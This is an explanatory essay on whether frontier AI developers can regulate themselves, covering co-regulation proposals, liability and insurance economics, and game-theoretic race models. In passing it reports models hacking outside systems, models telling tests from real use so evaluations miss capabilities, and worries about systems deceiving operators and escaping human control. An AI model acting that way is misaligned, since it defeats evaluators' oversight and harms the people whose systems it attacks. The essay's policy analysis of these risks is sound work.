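# Self-regulation by AI developers: when it can and cannot serve social goals

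## What self-regulation means and why it is proposed

Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or as an industry, without being required to by law. Lawyers, advertisers and stockbrokers have practised versions of it for decades. It is now one of the main proposals for governing frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government worried about what these companies may build can let them regulate themselves or bind them by law.

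*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes American leaders as swinging between leaving oversight to the industry and demanding strict approval before a powerful system reaches the market. In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of AI safety failures. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

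### Four arrangements

A single company can regulate itself. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta adopted this arrangement voluntarily and can end it.

Companies in an industry can also regulate themselves jointly. Several AI developers coordinate on safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, class such forums as self-regulation, along with companies' own safety policies and their voluntary commitments (public promises about future conduct that the law did not require them to make).

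Under co-regulation, companies write the detailed rules and the state requires, approves or enforces them. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes one such system, run by a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). The industry would pay for the FARO, independent directors and company representatives would sit on its board, and a federal agency would supervise it. Each developer would publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Google's precedents include FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a similar body for the reliability of the electricity grid.

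Finally, there are government rules. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to a public office.

It seems reasonable to separate co-regulation, such as FINRA's, from self-regulation, because a broker must stay in FINRA to trade with the public, while a developer can leave the Frontier Model Forum and keep training models. But people use these labels loosely. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, puts FINRA at the far end of a spectrum of self-regulation.

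### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost of a decision an externality when it falls on people other than the one who decides. A man who lights a bonfire in his garden during a dry August gets all of the enjoyment, while his neighbours carry much of the risk. He internalises that risk if he counts it as his own when deciding whether to light the fire. He might do so because he likes his neighbours, they would stop speaking to him, he would have to pay for their fences, or the town fines people for bonfires. Self-regulation relies mostly on conviction and reputation, plus whatever liability the general law already imposes.

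Suppose he promises to put the fire out if the wind picks up. The promise is a credible commitment if the neighbours have reason to expect him to keep it even when he has a strong reason to break it, such as twenty guests having just arrived. His word alone might give them that reason, but leaving a large deposit with the family next door would make the promise more credible.

Schuett and colleagues point out that some of the harms frontier AI systems impose on others might exceed what a developer could pay in compensation. Catastrophic risk, in this sense, is the chance of harm far beyond the means of the company responsible.

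### Two gaps

A company's interests can part from the public's in two places, and a small example separates them. The figures are invented and estimate nothing.

A hypothetical industry consists of two companies, each worth $50 billion. A catastrophe would wipe out both and cost everyone else $900 billion, for a total loss of $1,000 billion. Each company can take two precautions. Thorough testing costs it $1.5 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Delaying a release for further safety work costs $10 billion and lowers the chance by another 2 points. The expected saving to any group from either precaution is 2% of what that group would lose in a catastrophe.

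| Precaution by one company | Cost | Saving to that company | Saving to both companies | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing | $1.5bn | $1bn | $2bn | $20bn |
| Delay | $10bn | $1bn | $2bn | $20bn |

A company that considers only its own finances will skip testing, since it would pay $1.5 billion to save $1 billion. If both companies test, each pays $1.5 billion and saves $2 billion, for a net gain of $500 million. But each gains even more if it skips the tests while the other carries them out. This difference between what is best for one company and what is best for all the companies together is the firm-industry gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies the same free-rider problem among AI developers and concludes that they need some way of policing each other or sharing information. An industry body could, in principle, do that.

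Delay, by contrast, costs $10 billion and saves the two companies only $2 billion between them, so they would agree to leave it out. Counting everyone, it saves $20 billion, which is more than it costs. This difference between what is best for the companies together and what is best for everyone is the industry-society gap. Trust between the companies does not close it, because even a pact that both fully honoured would leave delay out.

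Competition for customers widens the firm-industry gap. Suppose a company that tests alone also loses $2 billion of business to its quicker rival. Testing now costs that company $3.5 billion, but the cost to the industry stays at $1.5 billion because the rival gains those sales. This pressure favours racing (developing at full speed) over pacing (holding development back so that safety work can keep up). A common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once) would remove the fear of losing those customers, but it would not by itself make the companies want a rule strict enough to include delay.

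### Which social goals

The main goal in this debate is avoiding catastrophe. Schuett and colleagues list the main worries: AI that gives instructions for biological weapons, systems that deceive their operators, and autonomous agents that acquire resources and escape human control. Developers have at least some stake of their own in preventing these outcomes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that many of the most severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are generally less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals.

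Companies have less of their own at stake in many of society's other goals. If an AI system replaces a firm's clerks, its developer collects a subscription and the clerks bear the loss, so the company's own saving in the table would be roughly zero. Commercial interest partly supports fair access, because developers have a reason to spread their products widely, but only among people who can pay. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

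Whoever writes the rules also helps decide which of these goals get rules. Google would confine its FARO to frontier models and their security risks. For jobs, it recommends better data, training schemes and, if unemployment rises, possibly stronger unemployment insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that by sorting harms this way, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

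### What developers know and outsiders do not

AI companies determine much of what makes a model dangerous or safe before the public hears of it. They decide when to start a training run, which dangerous capabilities to look for, how thoroughly to test for them, and what results should worry them. They also decide whether their own staff may use a model before its release, and what to do when an employee raises an alarm. Capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so the company may discover them late, and a regulator even later. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, only people inside the company knew of the warnings, and they were also best placed to act on them.

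Access to the finished model would not fully solve this. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants mandatory audits of all frontier developers, says in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that as models grow more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they act as they do. Audits could narrow the developers' advantage, depending on the terms of the audit. In Google's version, auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to findings before the report became final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public would still learn rather little. Google's reasons for these terms are to protect intellectual property and sensitive security findings.

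### The case for self-regulation

Advocates start from this imbalance of knowledge. City Journal argues that nobody in government can work out what is possible to regulate, or should try to, and that the companies causing the disruption will have to set the direction. Some opponents accept part of this premise. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information. They conclude that the state should begin by mandating broad principles, with close oversight, while it builds the capacity to write more specific rules.

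Self-regulation is also proposed because companies can revise their own policies quickly. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that regulations become outdated faster than the technology they govern. For example, the EU's AI Act identifies frontier models using a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in training. Google would start at 10^26 and promptly replace that threshold with a standard based on capabilities, because it believes a count of operations catches some harmless models and misses some risky ones. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

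Self-regulation is also proposed because AI development crosses national borders. A Hoover Institution paper argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which AI capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public and anyone can buy the computing power. A company's own rules can at least cover its models wherever it trains or sells them.

The argument that bears most directly on the two gaps is that fear can motivate companies to regulate themselves. A disaster could ruin the company that caused it and drag down its competitors, so the industry has a self-interested reason to be careful. According to Basu, Anthropic warns investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial version of the argument at the White House when he said that companies earn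 trust through safety. Gavoor adds that companies also fear the state will impose rules if they do not restrain themselves.

Trump supports self-regulation and has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies that signed an accord to police their own AI development were accepting responsibility for safety. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has also called for voluntary commitments. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the engineering professor Shri Narayanan credits the accord with balancing regulation against the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

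### The case against

Critics' first objection is conflict of interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), legal scholar Zephyr Teachout writes that the companies have requested immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that handles only AI, and federal preemption, which would override state laws. The request for immunity complicates both sides' arguments. Competitors may well need some legal room to agree on safety practices, which would help with the firm-industry gap, but they could use the same room to agree on rules that benefit only the industry.

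Critics also point to competition. Schuett and colleagues expect that, without regulation, market incentives will push developers to underinvest in safety. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told AP that race dynamics drive unsafe decisions whose consequences the American people bear. He said only strong liability, regulation and a change in those dynamics would reduce the harm.

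Voluntary promises also carry no penalty for breaking them. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but a signatory that drops it faces no legal sanction. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* made the same objection to an earlier round of White House pledges, calling a promise without enforceable penalties or a watchdog a handshake agreement.

Other critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, calls developers' voluntary action alone insufficient and names regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements as ways to make companies bear costs that now fall on others. Schuett and colleagues argue on democratic grounds that elected governments ought to have a say in how a technology with such large effects on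 society develops. This argument would hold even if companies behaved impeccably.

AI developers disagree about how they should be regulated. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to test frontier models and block any release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord and called it only a start. Microsoft, in a 2023 blueprint, asked for a regulator that would license powerful models. OpenAI wants to build up an existing federal testing centre but does not address whether the centre should be able to halt a release. Google prefers certification to a discretionary power to block. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that a delay of even a month could lose the United States its lead. It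 offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

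## How much of a catastrophe a company would pay for

Suppose only one company develops frontier AI. It has no rivals to race against or to profit from its caution, so the firm-industry gap disappears. Only the industry-society gap is left, and economists have a standard way to estimate it.

The usual model of accidents treats safety as something a company buys for as long as it is worth the money. Let x be what the company spends on precautions, L the loss if an accident happens, and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. The expected cost to society is

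x + p(x) · L

and it is lowest where the last dollar of precaution saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the same x. It has internalised the risk, whatever its managers feel about it.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, just as he would if the harm had been $30,000. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court might award against it. If everything the company has to lose, y, is less than the harm, L, the company minimises x + p(x) · y instead. Because L is not in that sum, making the disaster ten times worse would not change the company's spending.

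### A $20 trillion disaster

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company is worth $1 trillion, a possible disaster would cost the world $20 trillion, and a $10 billion safety measure would cut the chance of that disaster by half a percentage point. Society would gain $100 billion in expectation (0.5% of $20 trillion), ten times the price of the measure. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so it would gain at most $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion), half the price, and would decline to buy the measure.

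More generally, this company will buy a measure only if the benefit to society is at least twenty times the measure's cost, because the disaster is twenty times the company's size. It will not buy measures whose benefit to society is between one and twenty times their cost.

If the disaster instead caused $800 billion in harm, the company could just about pay for it. The same half-point reduction in risk would then be worth $4 billion to society, and also to the company if the law made it pay in full. The company would buy the measure at $3 billion but still refuse it at $10 billion, and rightly, because it would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. More generally, a party whose assets cover the harm has the right incentives when deciding whether to take up a risky activity and how carefully to carry it out (Shavell 2005).

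A company that underinvests in safety may still spend a great deal on it. Suppose that with no precautions the chance of the $20 trillion disaster is 2%, that the first $5 billion of spending halves it, that the next $10 billion halves it again, and the next $20 billion again. (The formula is p = 2% × 5/(5 + x), with x in billions.) The model then gives these choices:

| What the company has to lose | What it spends on safety | Chance of disaster that remains |
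|---|---|---|
| $250bn | nothing | 2% |
| $1tn | $5bn | 1% |
| $4tn | $15bn | 0.5% |
| $20tn (the whole loss) | about $40bn | about 0.2% |

The $1 trillion company spends enough to halve the risk. It stops when further spending would no longer pay for itself, at about an eighth of what society would want it to spend. So even a company with a large safety budget can fall far short of that amount.

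Shavell points to another distortion, in the decision whether to undertake an activity at all. His example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it has only $100 million to forfeit. The equivalent decision for an AI developer is whether to train a model. Suppose a new model would earn the company $50 billion but carried that 2% chance of disaster. The company's own expected loss is $20 billion, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to the world is $400 billion, so training the model makes sense for society only if its benefits to everyone else exceed $350 billion. The benefits might be that large, but the company has no need to check before going ahead.

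This reasoning implies that companies will provide too little safety and engage in too much risky activity, to a degree that depends roughly on how far the harm exceeds what the company has to lose. It cannot establish the real probabilities or what any actual chief executive wants. Shavell's 2005 model concerns individuals, though he expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms.

As a technical exception, a company that an accident would bankrupt can take too much precaution. If the accident happens, the company would have lost the money it spent on precautions to victims anyway, so each dollar of precaution effectively costs it less than a dollar. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) shows that this can lead to too much precaution only when precaution lowers the probability of harm, not when it lowers only the size. The discount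 hardly matters for rare disasters, since at a 2% chance of an accident it is about two cents on the dollar.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of judgment-proof behaviour in environmental liability. Its author, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, was surprised to conclude that other distortions probably matter more in AI. He asks whether developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions, clearly could. It was doubtful in 2025 that the start-ups could. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. If the loss were in the trillions, every developer in his survey would be judgment-proof, or close to it.

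### Liability and punitive damages

The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care, and Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the $10 billion measure lowers the chance of disaster from 2% to 1.5%, and a court would regard it as proper care. Under strict liability the company would skip the measure, because its expected cost is $20 billion without it and $25 billion with it ($10 billion for the measure and $15 billion of remaining risk). Under negligence the company would take the measure, because doing so frees it from liability altogether and reduces its expected cost from $20 billion to $10 billion. Only a company worth less than $500 billion would still find it cheaper to be negligent.

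A negligence rule, which frees a company from liability if it took proper care, may not help much with AI. Someone has to know what proper care was, and the developers themselves are still working that out. Freedom from liability is also worth little to a company that the disaster would destroy anyway, by wrecking its customers or its data centres. Such a company has much the same incentives as it would under strict liability.

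Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as a deterrent, are also limited by what the company owns. If a $20 trillion disaster has already taken everything a company has, another $20 trillion in punitive damages takes nothing more. They could do more after a smaller accident or a near miss, when the company still has money to lose. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would extend special liability to events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. If each near miss cost the company $100 billion, and the $10 billion measure made one ten percentage points less likely, the measure would save the company another $10 billion in expectation. Added to the $5 billion from before, that makes $15 billion, so the measure is now worth buying. But courts would have to agree on what counted as a near miss.

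Law and politics also reduce the company's stake in other ways. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for some harms from interactions among many AI agents, because nobody could trace the cause to one developer. He also notes that governments cannot credibly promise not to rescue an industry they regard as critical. If the owners expected a rescue to preserve half the company's value, the half-point cut in risk would be worth $2.5 billion to them instead of $5 billion. Trout took a cursory look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, where such help seemed quite limited, although the companies did rely on the government's emergency response.

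The law can also put more at stake than the company's own assets. Shavell discusses extending liability to parent companies and other parties with money and control, and imposing criminal penalties on people who would take the risk if they stood to lose only their assets. The threat of prison can deter a manager even when the company has no assets left. He also considers direct safety regulation, which can force a company to take precautions it otherwise would not. Regulation still leaves too much risky activity, because a company that follows the rules does not pay for the expected harm. Its effectiveness also depends on the regulator's ability to write suitable rules.

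### Insurance

If a company had to insure against the full cost of a disaster, the insurer would charge for the whole risk. The company would have to pay a yearly premium for a remote loss that it could never cover itself, and the premium would fall as the company became safer.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of his premium on losses he would never have borne. For the AI company, the share is 95%. At a 2% risk, a fair premium for the full $20 trillion would be $400 billion, while the company's own expected loss is $20 billion.

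So the law would have to require companies to buy insurance, but the supply would be limited. Trout puts the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at around $1.1 trillion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves catastrophic AI risk largely uninsured. A compulsory policy at his $20 billion limit would cover a thousandth of the damage from the disaster. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point would save the insurer $100 million in expected claims, so it could not sensibly offer a discount large enough to pay for a $10 billion measure.

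Trout's case for compulsory insurance therefore rests less on pricing than on the other things insurers do. They inspect companies, refuse to cover careless ones, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Trout expects them to do this well for AI catastrophes because they would have to pool their capacity, as nuclear insurers did, and would not be competing for the same customers. He would cap liability well above what developers could pay. He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, though in the model, doing less may be part of what society wants.

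Shavell warns that compulsory full cover makes things worse if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, because the company no longer risks even its own assets and its premium stays the same whatever it does. He imagines a utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy, which skips inspections and staff training that its insurer cannot see. An AI insurer would need much more access to developers than most outsiders now have. The argument for compulsory insurance is fairly strong for accidents that cost in the low billions. For the larger disasters that dominate the debate, insurance could set a minimum standard, but the company would still be paying for only a small fraction of the risk.

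### Customers, investors and staff

Customers push companies towards safety, but mostly the customers' own safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that hurt the buyer from those that hurt strangers. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, so a developer that fixes the problem gains business. Making the chatbot less useful for building a biological weapon doesn't make it better for those customers. Trout thinks a survey of machine-learning researchers supports this view. In the survey, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority, and fewer of them said "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday problems like bias.

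A severe accident could still drive customers away. Trout wrote in 2025 that no rare, severe AI accident had yet happened, so there was no direct evidence of how one would affect the industry's reputation. The nearest evidence comes from aviation and nuclear power. Demand for air travel fell after fatal crashes. Public and regulatory backlash badly damaged the nuclear industry's profits after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. After Three Mile Island, American operators concluded that their fortunes depended on one another and set up their own safety body. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

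But lost sales, a collapsed share price and court damages all come out of the same $1 trillion. Reputation can therefore raise a company's stake from what the courts would take to the company's full value, which helps where liability is weak, but it cannot raise the stake any further. The $5 billion in the example already assumes the full value. For the same reason, a fall in a company's share price after a smaller AI incident would reflect what shareholders expect to lose and leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

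Shareholders who also own shares across the rest of the economy are a partial exception. Suppose the disaster would cost the company's shareholders another $4 trillion on those other holdings. They would then have $5 trillion at stake, so the half-point cut would be worth $25 billion to them and they should want the company to pay $10 billion for it. To make the company pay, they would have to know about the risk, agree on it and have enough votes to overrule the management.

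Trout cites a large body of sociological research finding that managers tend to resist safety spending that conflicts with profit. They hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter, while a disaster with a 2% chance will probably happen after they leave or not at all. People also either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly overweight them. Older firms in industries that have already had a disaster tend to do better.

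Employees may have more leverage than shareholders. Much of a young AI company's value is in its staff, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff credibly threatened to leave in large numbers when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. But they were backing Altman against the board, so employees do not necessarily use their leverage to press for safety.

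### The owners would be victims too

The discussion so far has counted only the company's financial losses. Its leaders could also lose their lives and families, and bankruptcy cannot limit that loss. If a disaster would kill them along with everyone else, they would presumably pay to prevent it.

Owners and employees would pay something to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 of them would each give $100,000 to cut that risk by half a percentage point. That adds $1 billion to the $5 billion the company was already willing to spend. A founder with a $200 billion fortune might supply the missing $4 billion himself and think it cheap. Personal spending is the most plausible channel for closing the gap, because the company's balance sheet does not limit it.

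It still counts only the lives of the people deciding and those they care about. A $20 trillion disaster might kill a great many people without harming anyone in the company's head office. Where it would kill everyone, the leaders' own stake is a tiny share of the total, so they might buy the $10 billion measure but refuse one costing $80 billion, even though that would also be worth having. They also stand to gain more than most people from success. Altman has written that advanced AI could fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics, and someone who expects to lead that work may accept odds that the public would not.

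The leaders' public statements do not suggest ignorance of the danger. Trout cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, far above any probability in the example, while his company kept building AI. One can read that as insincerity, as confidence that his company would lower the odds, or as a belief that others would build the technology anyway, and the model gives no way to tell which reading is right.

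### The most optimistic developer acts first

How much a developer's leaders sincerely worry about a catastrophe depends on how large they think the risk is, and the people who run frontier developers are not a random sample. Those who thought the danger greatest may never have started. Trout argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overvalued the prize. It applies even to a single company with no rivals left, since that company also emerged from a selection process.

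The problem grows with the number of developers, even if none of them cares about profit. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies it to AI. For example, several developers might be able to build a model that is too dangerous to release. Each studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. Because one release is enough, however many of the others hold back, the chance of a mistaken release rises from 10% with one developer to 41% with five and 65% with ten, if their errors are independent.

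Better motives would not help much, because nobody in this example is greedy or in a hurry. The error comes from the judgment of whichever developer is most confident. A rule that nobody releases until three of the five agree would cut the chance of a mistake from 41% to just under 1%. Trout suggests that a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, could come close to letting them vote on each other's conduct. These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. Developers that rely on the same tests and hire from the same small group of researchers may well all make the same mistake, and then a vote would release the model too.

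## Models of developers competing under a shared risk

Even a company with no rivals spends too little on safety, because it counts only its own losses. A company with rivals has another reason to spend too little, since it also fears that caution will let them take the lead. Economists study this with models in which each company chooses what is best for itself, given what the others do. They call an outcome an equilibrium if no company could gain by changing its own choice alone, even when the outcome is bad for all of them.

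### A race that precautions slow down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work still builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

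Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e, but only if the AI turns out safe, so the gain is (ε/µ) · s · e. Against that, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and it has now made that win riskier, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop trimming where the gain equals the cost:

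s = µ / (e · n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams take every precaution, three teams accept a 33% chance of disaster, and five teams accept a 60% chance. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 20%.

Precautions hurt these teams only by lowering their chances of winning the race. If an agreement bound them all to complete safety, each would keep the same chance of winning and the disaster would never happen. All of the risk therefore comes from the gap between what is best for each firm and what is best for the industry. Real agreements would probably achieve less, since safety work also takes money and time.

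Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that learns its rival is close behind. In the model, however, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other's choices.

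### Pledges with a punishment attached

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied whether promises to work safely help. In their model, two companies race over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a company can work safely, which costs something and moves it one step forward, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it v steps, where v is more than 1. A company that works unsafely in every round loses everything with probability p.

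If both companies cut corners, they finish v times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. The pair is better off this way when v(1 − p) is greater than 1. If v = 1.5, that is true for any risk p below 33%.

Above a risk of 33%, the pair would do better by working safely, but each company may still earn more by working unsafely. Suppose half of the rivals it might meet are safe and half are unsafe. A safe company shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one. On average, the unsafe company wins three times as much, and it finishes v times sooner. Safety therefore earns more only if 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, which at v = 1.5 means a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, each company earns more by working unsafely, even though the pair would earn more if both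 worked safely. In Han and colleagues' model, companies copy whichever strategy has earned more, and unsafe work spreads in this range.

They then let the two companies pledge, before the race, to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. If a company signs and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. Nobody punishes a company that refuses to sign.

Pledges reduced unsafe work in the range of conflict. In the lower part of that range, the most successful companies signed, kept their word with other signers and punished partners who cheated. They also cut corners against anyone who would not sign, so a company could not gain by refusing the pledge and then racing a careful rival. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, companies that signed and cheated reappeared.

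Han and colleagues present this as a way to avoid over-regulation, because punishing every unsafe company would also stop risk-taking when the risk is low and both companies gain from taking it. That argument applies poorly to catastrophic risk. In their model, a disaster harms only the company that cut corners. If a disaster would hurt everyone, a company that refuses to sign endangers those that did, and they add to the danger when they respond by cutting corners too. The model also requires someone who can detect a broken pledge and slow down the company that broke it. Han and colleagues suggest damaging that company's public reputation, which may not slow it much if its customers care mainly about having the best AI model.

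People do not seem to play this kind of game quite as the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development. In theory, players should have become more cautious as the risk rose, but the planned comparison between the two higher risk levels found no clear difference. Exploratory analysis instead linked unsafe choices to the rival's last move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. If that is right, how companies respond to each other matters at least as much as how dangerous they think the technology is.

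### When two rivals slow down without a government

Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow frontier development raised the question of whether profit-seeking companies would ever slow down voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) answer this question in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with a model of two companies that can change their development speed at any time.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which determines how fast its capability grows. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a hazard, the rate at which disaster may strike, which stays the same or rises as the company gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently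 ends both companies' profits, whichever company caused it.

Until then, a company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Development costs nothing, and the companies discount future profits at rate r. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed g along the threshold.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the threshold, each earning a profit of 1. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and no disaster threatens them. A stream of profit that grows steadily is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, so

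value of joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. The hazard can rise as the companies pull away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, λ, the constant hazard that would leave racing worth exactly as much. It works like extra discounting:

value of joint racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing is worth at least as much when the number under its line is no larger, which is when

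λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the two companies get by racing together. So they prefer to pace together only if the effective hazard is at least as large as the growth they would give up. For example, if racing made profits grow 50 percentage points a year faster, an effective hazard of 0.3 a year, or about a one in four chance of disaster each year, would not be enough to make them want to slow down.

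In one of the paper's numerical cases, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, with time in arbitrary units. Joint pacing is worth 0.400 (1/2.5) and joint racing is worth 0.345 (1/2.9). Both companies would be better off if both paced, because the hazard of 0.9 is well above the 0.5 of growth at stake.

But they may not end up pacing, because that depends on what each does in response to the other. Fudenberg and Koh work out the equilibria separately, for strategies that depend only on where the companies and the threshold currently stand:

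| Effective hazard | In the numerical case | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same number as in the comparison of values, but for a separate reason. A company can always stop pacing and race, and it only earns more if its rival goes slower, so it can get at least the value of joint racing whatever the rival does. When the value of joint racing exceeds that of joint pacing, no understanding to pace can last.

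The upper cutoff applies to a company whose rival will race regardless. When both companies slow down, each gives up some growth from its own development but avoids some of the damage from its rival's. A company that slows down alone gives up the same growth but avoids none of that damage. Its loss is (1 − g)α, or 1.0 in the numerical case, compared with a net loss of 0.5 for each company when both slow down. A company will slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds this larger loss.

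At a hazard of 0.9, the companies are in the middle range, where the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose one company is slightly ahead and slows to the threshold's speed until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing and the leader then has to race as well, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing all along. If the rival joins it in pacing, slowing down is worth about 0.370, which makes it the better choice even though the hazard is the same.

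Public statements from the industry fit the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. But a company that meant to race anyway could say the same thing.

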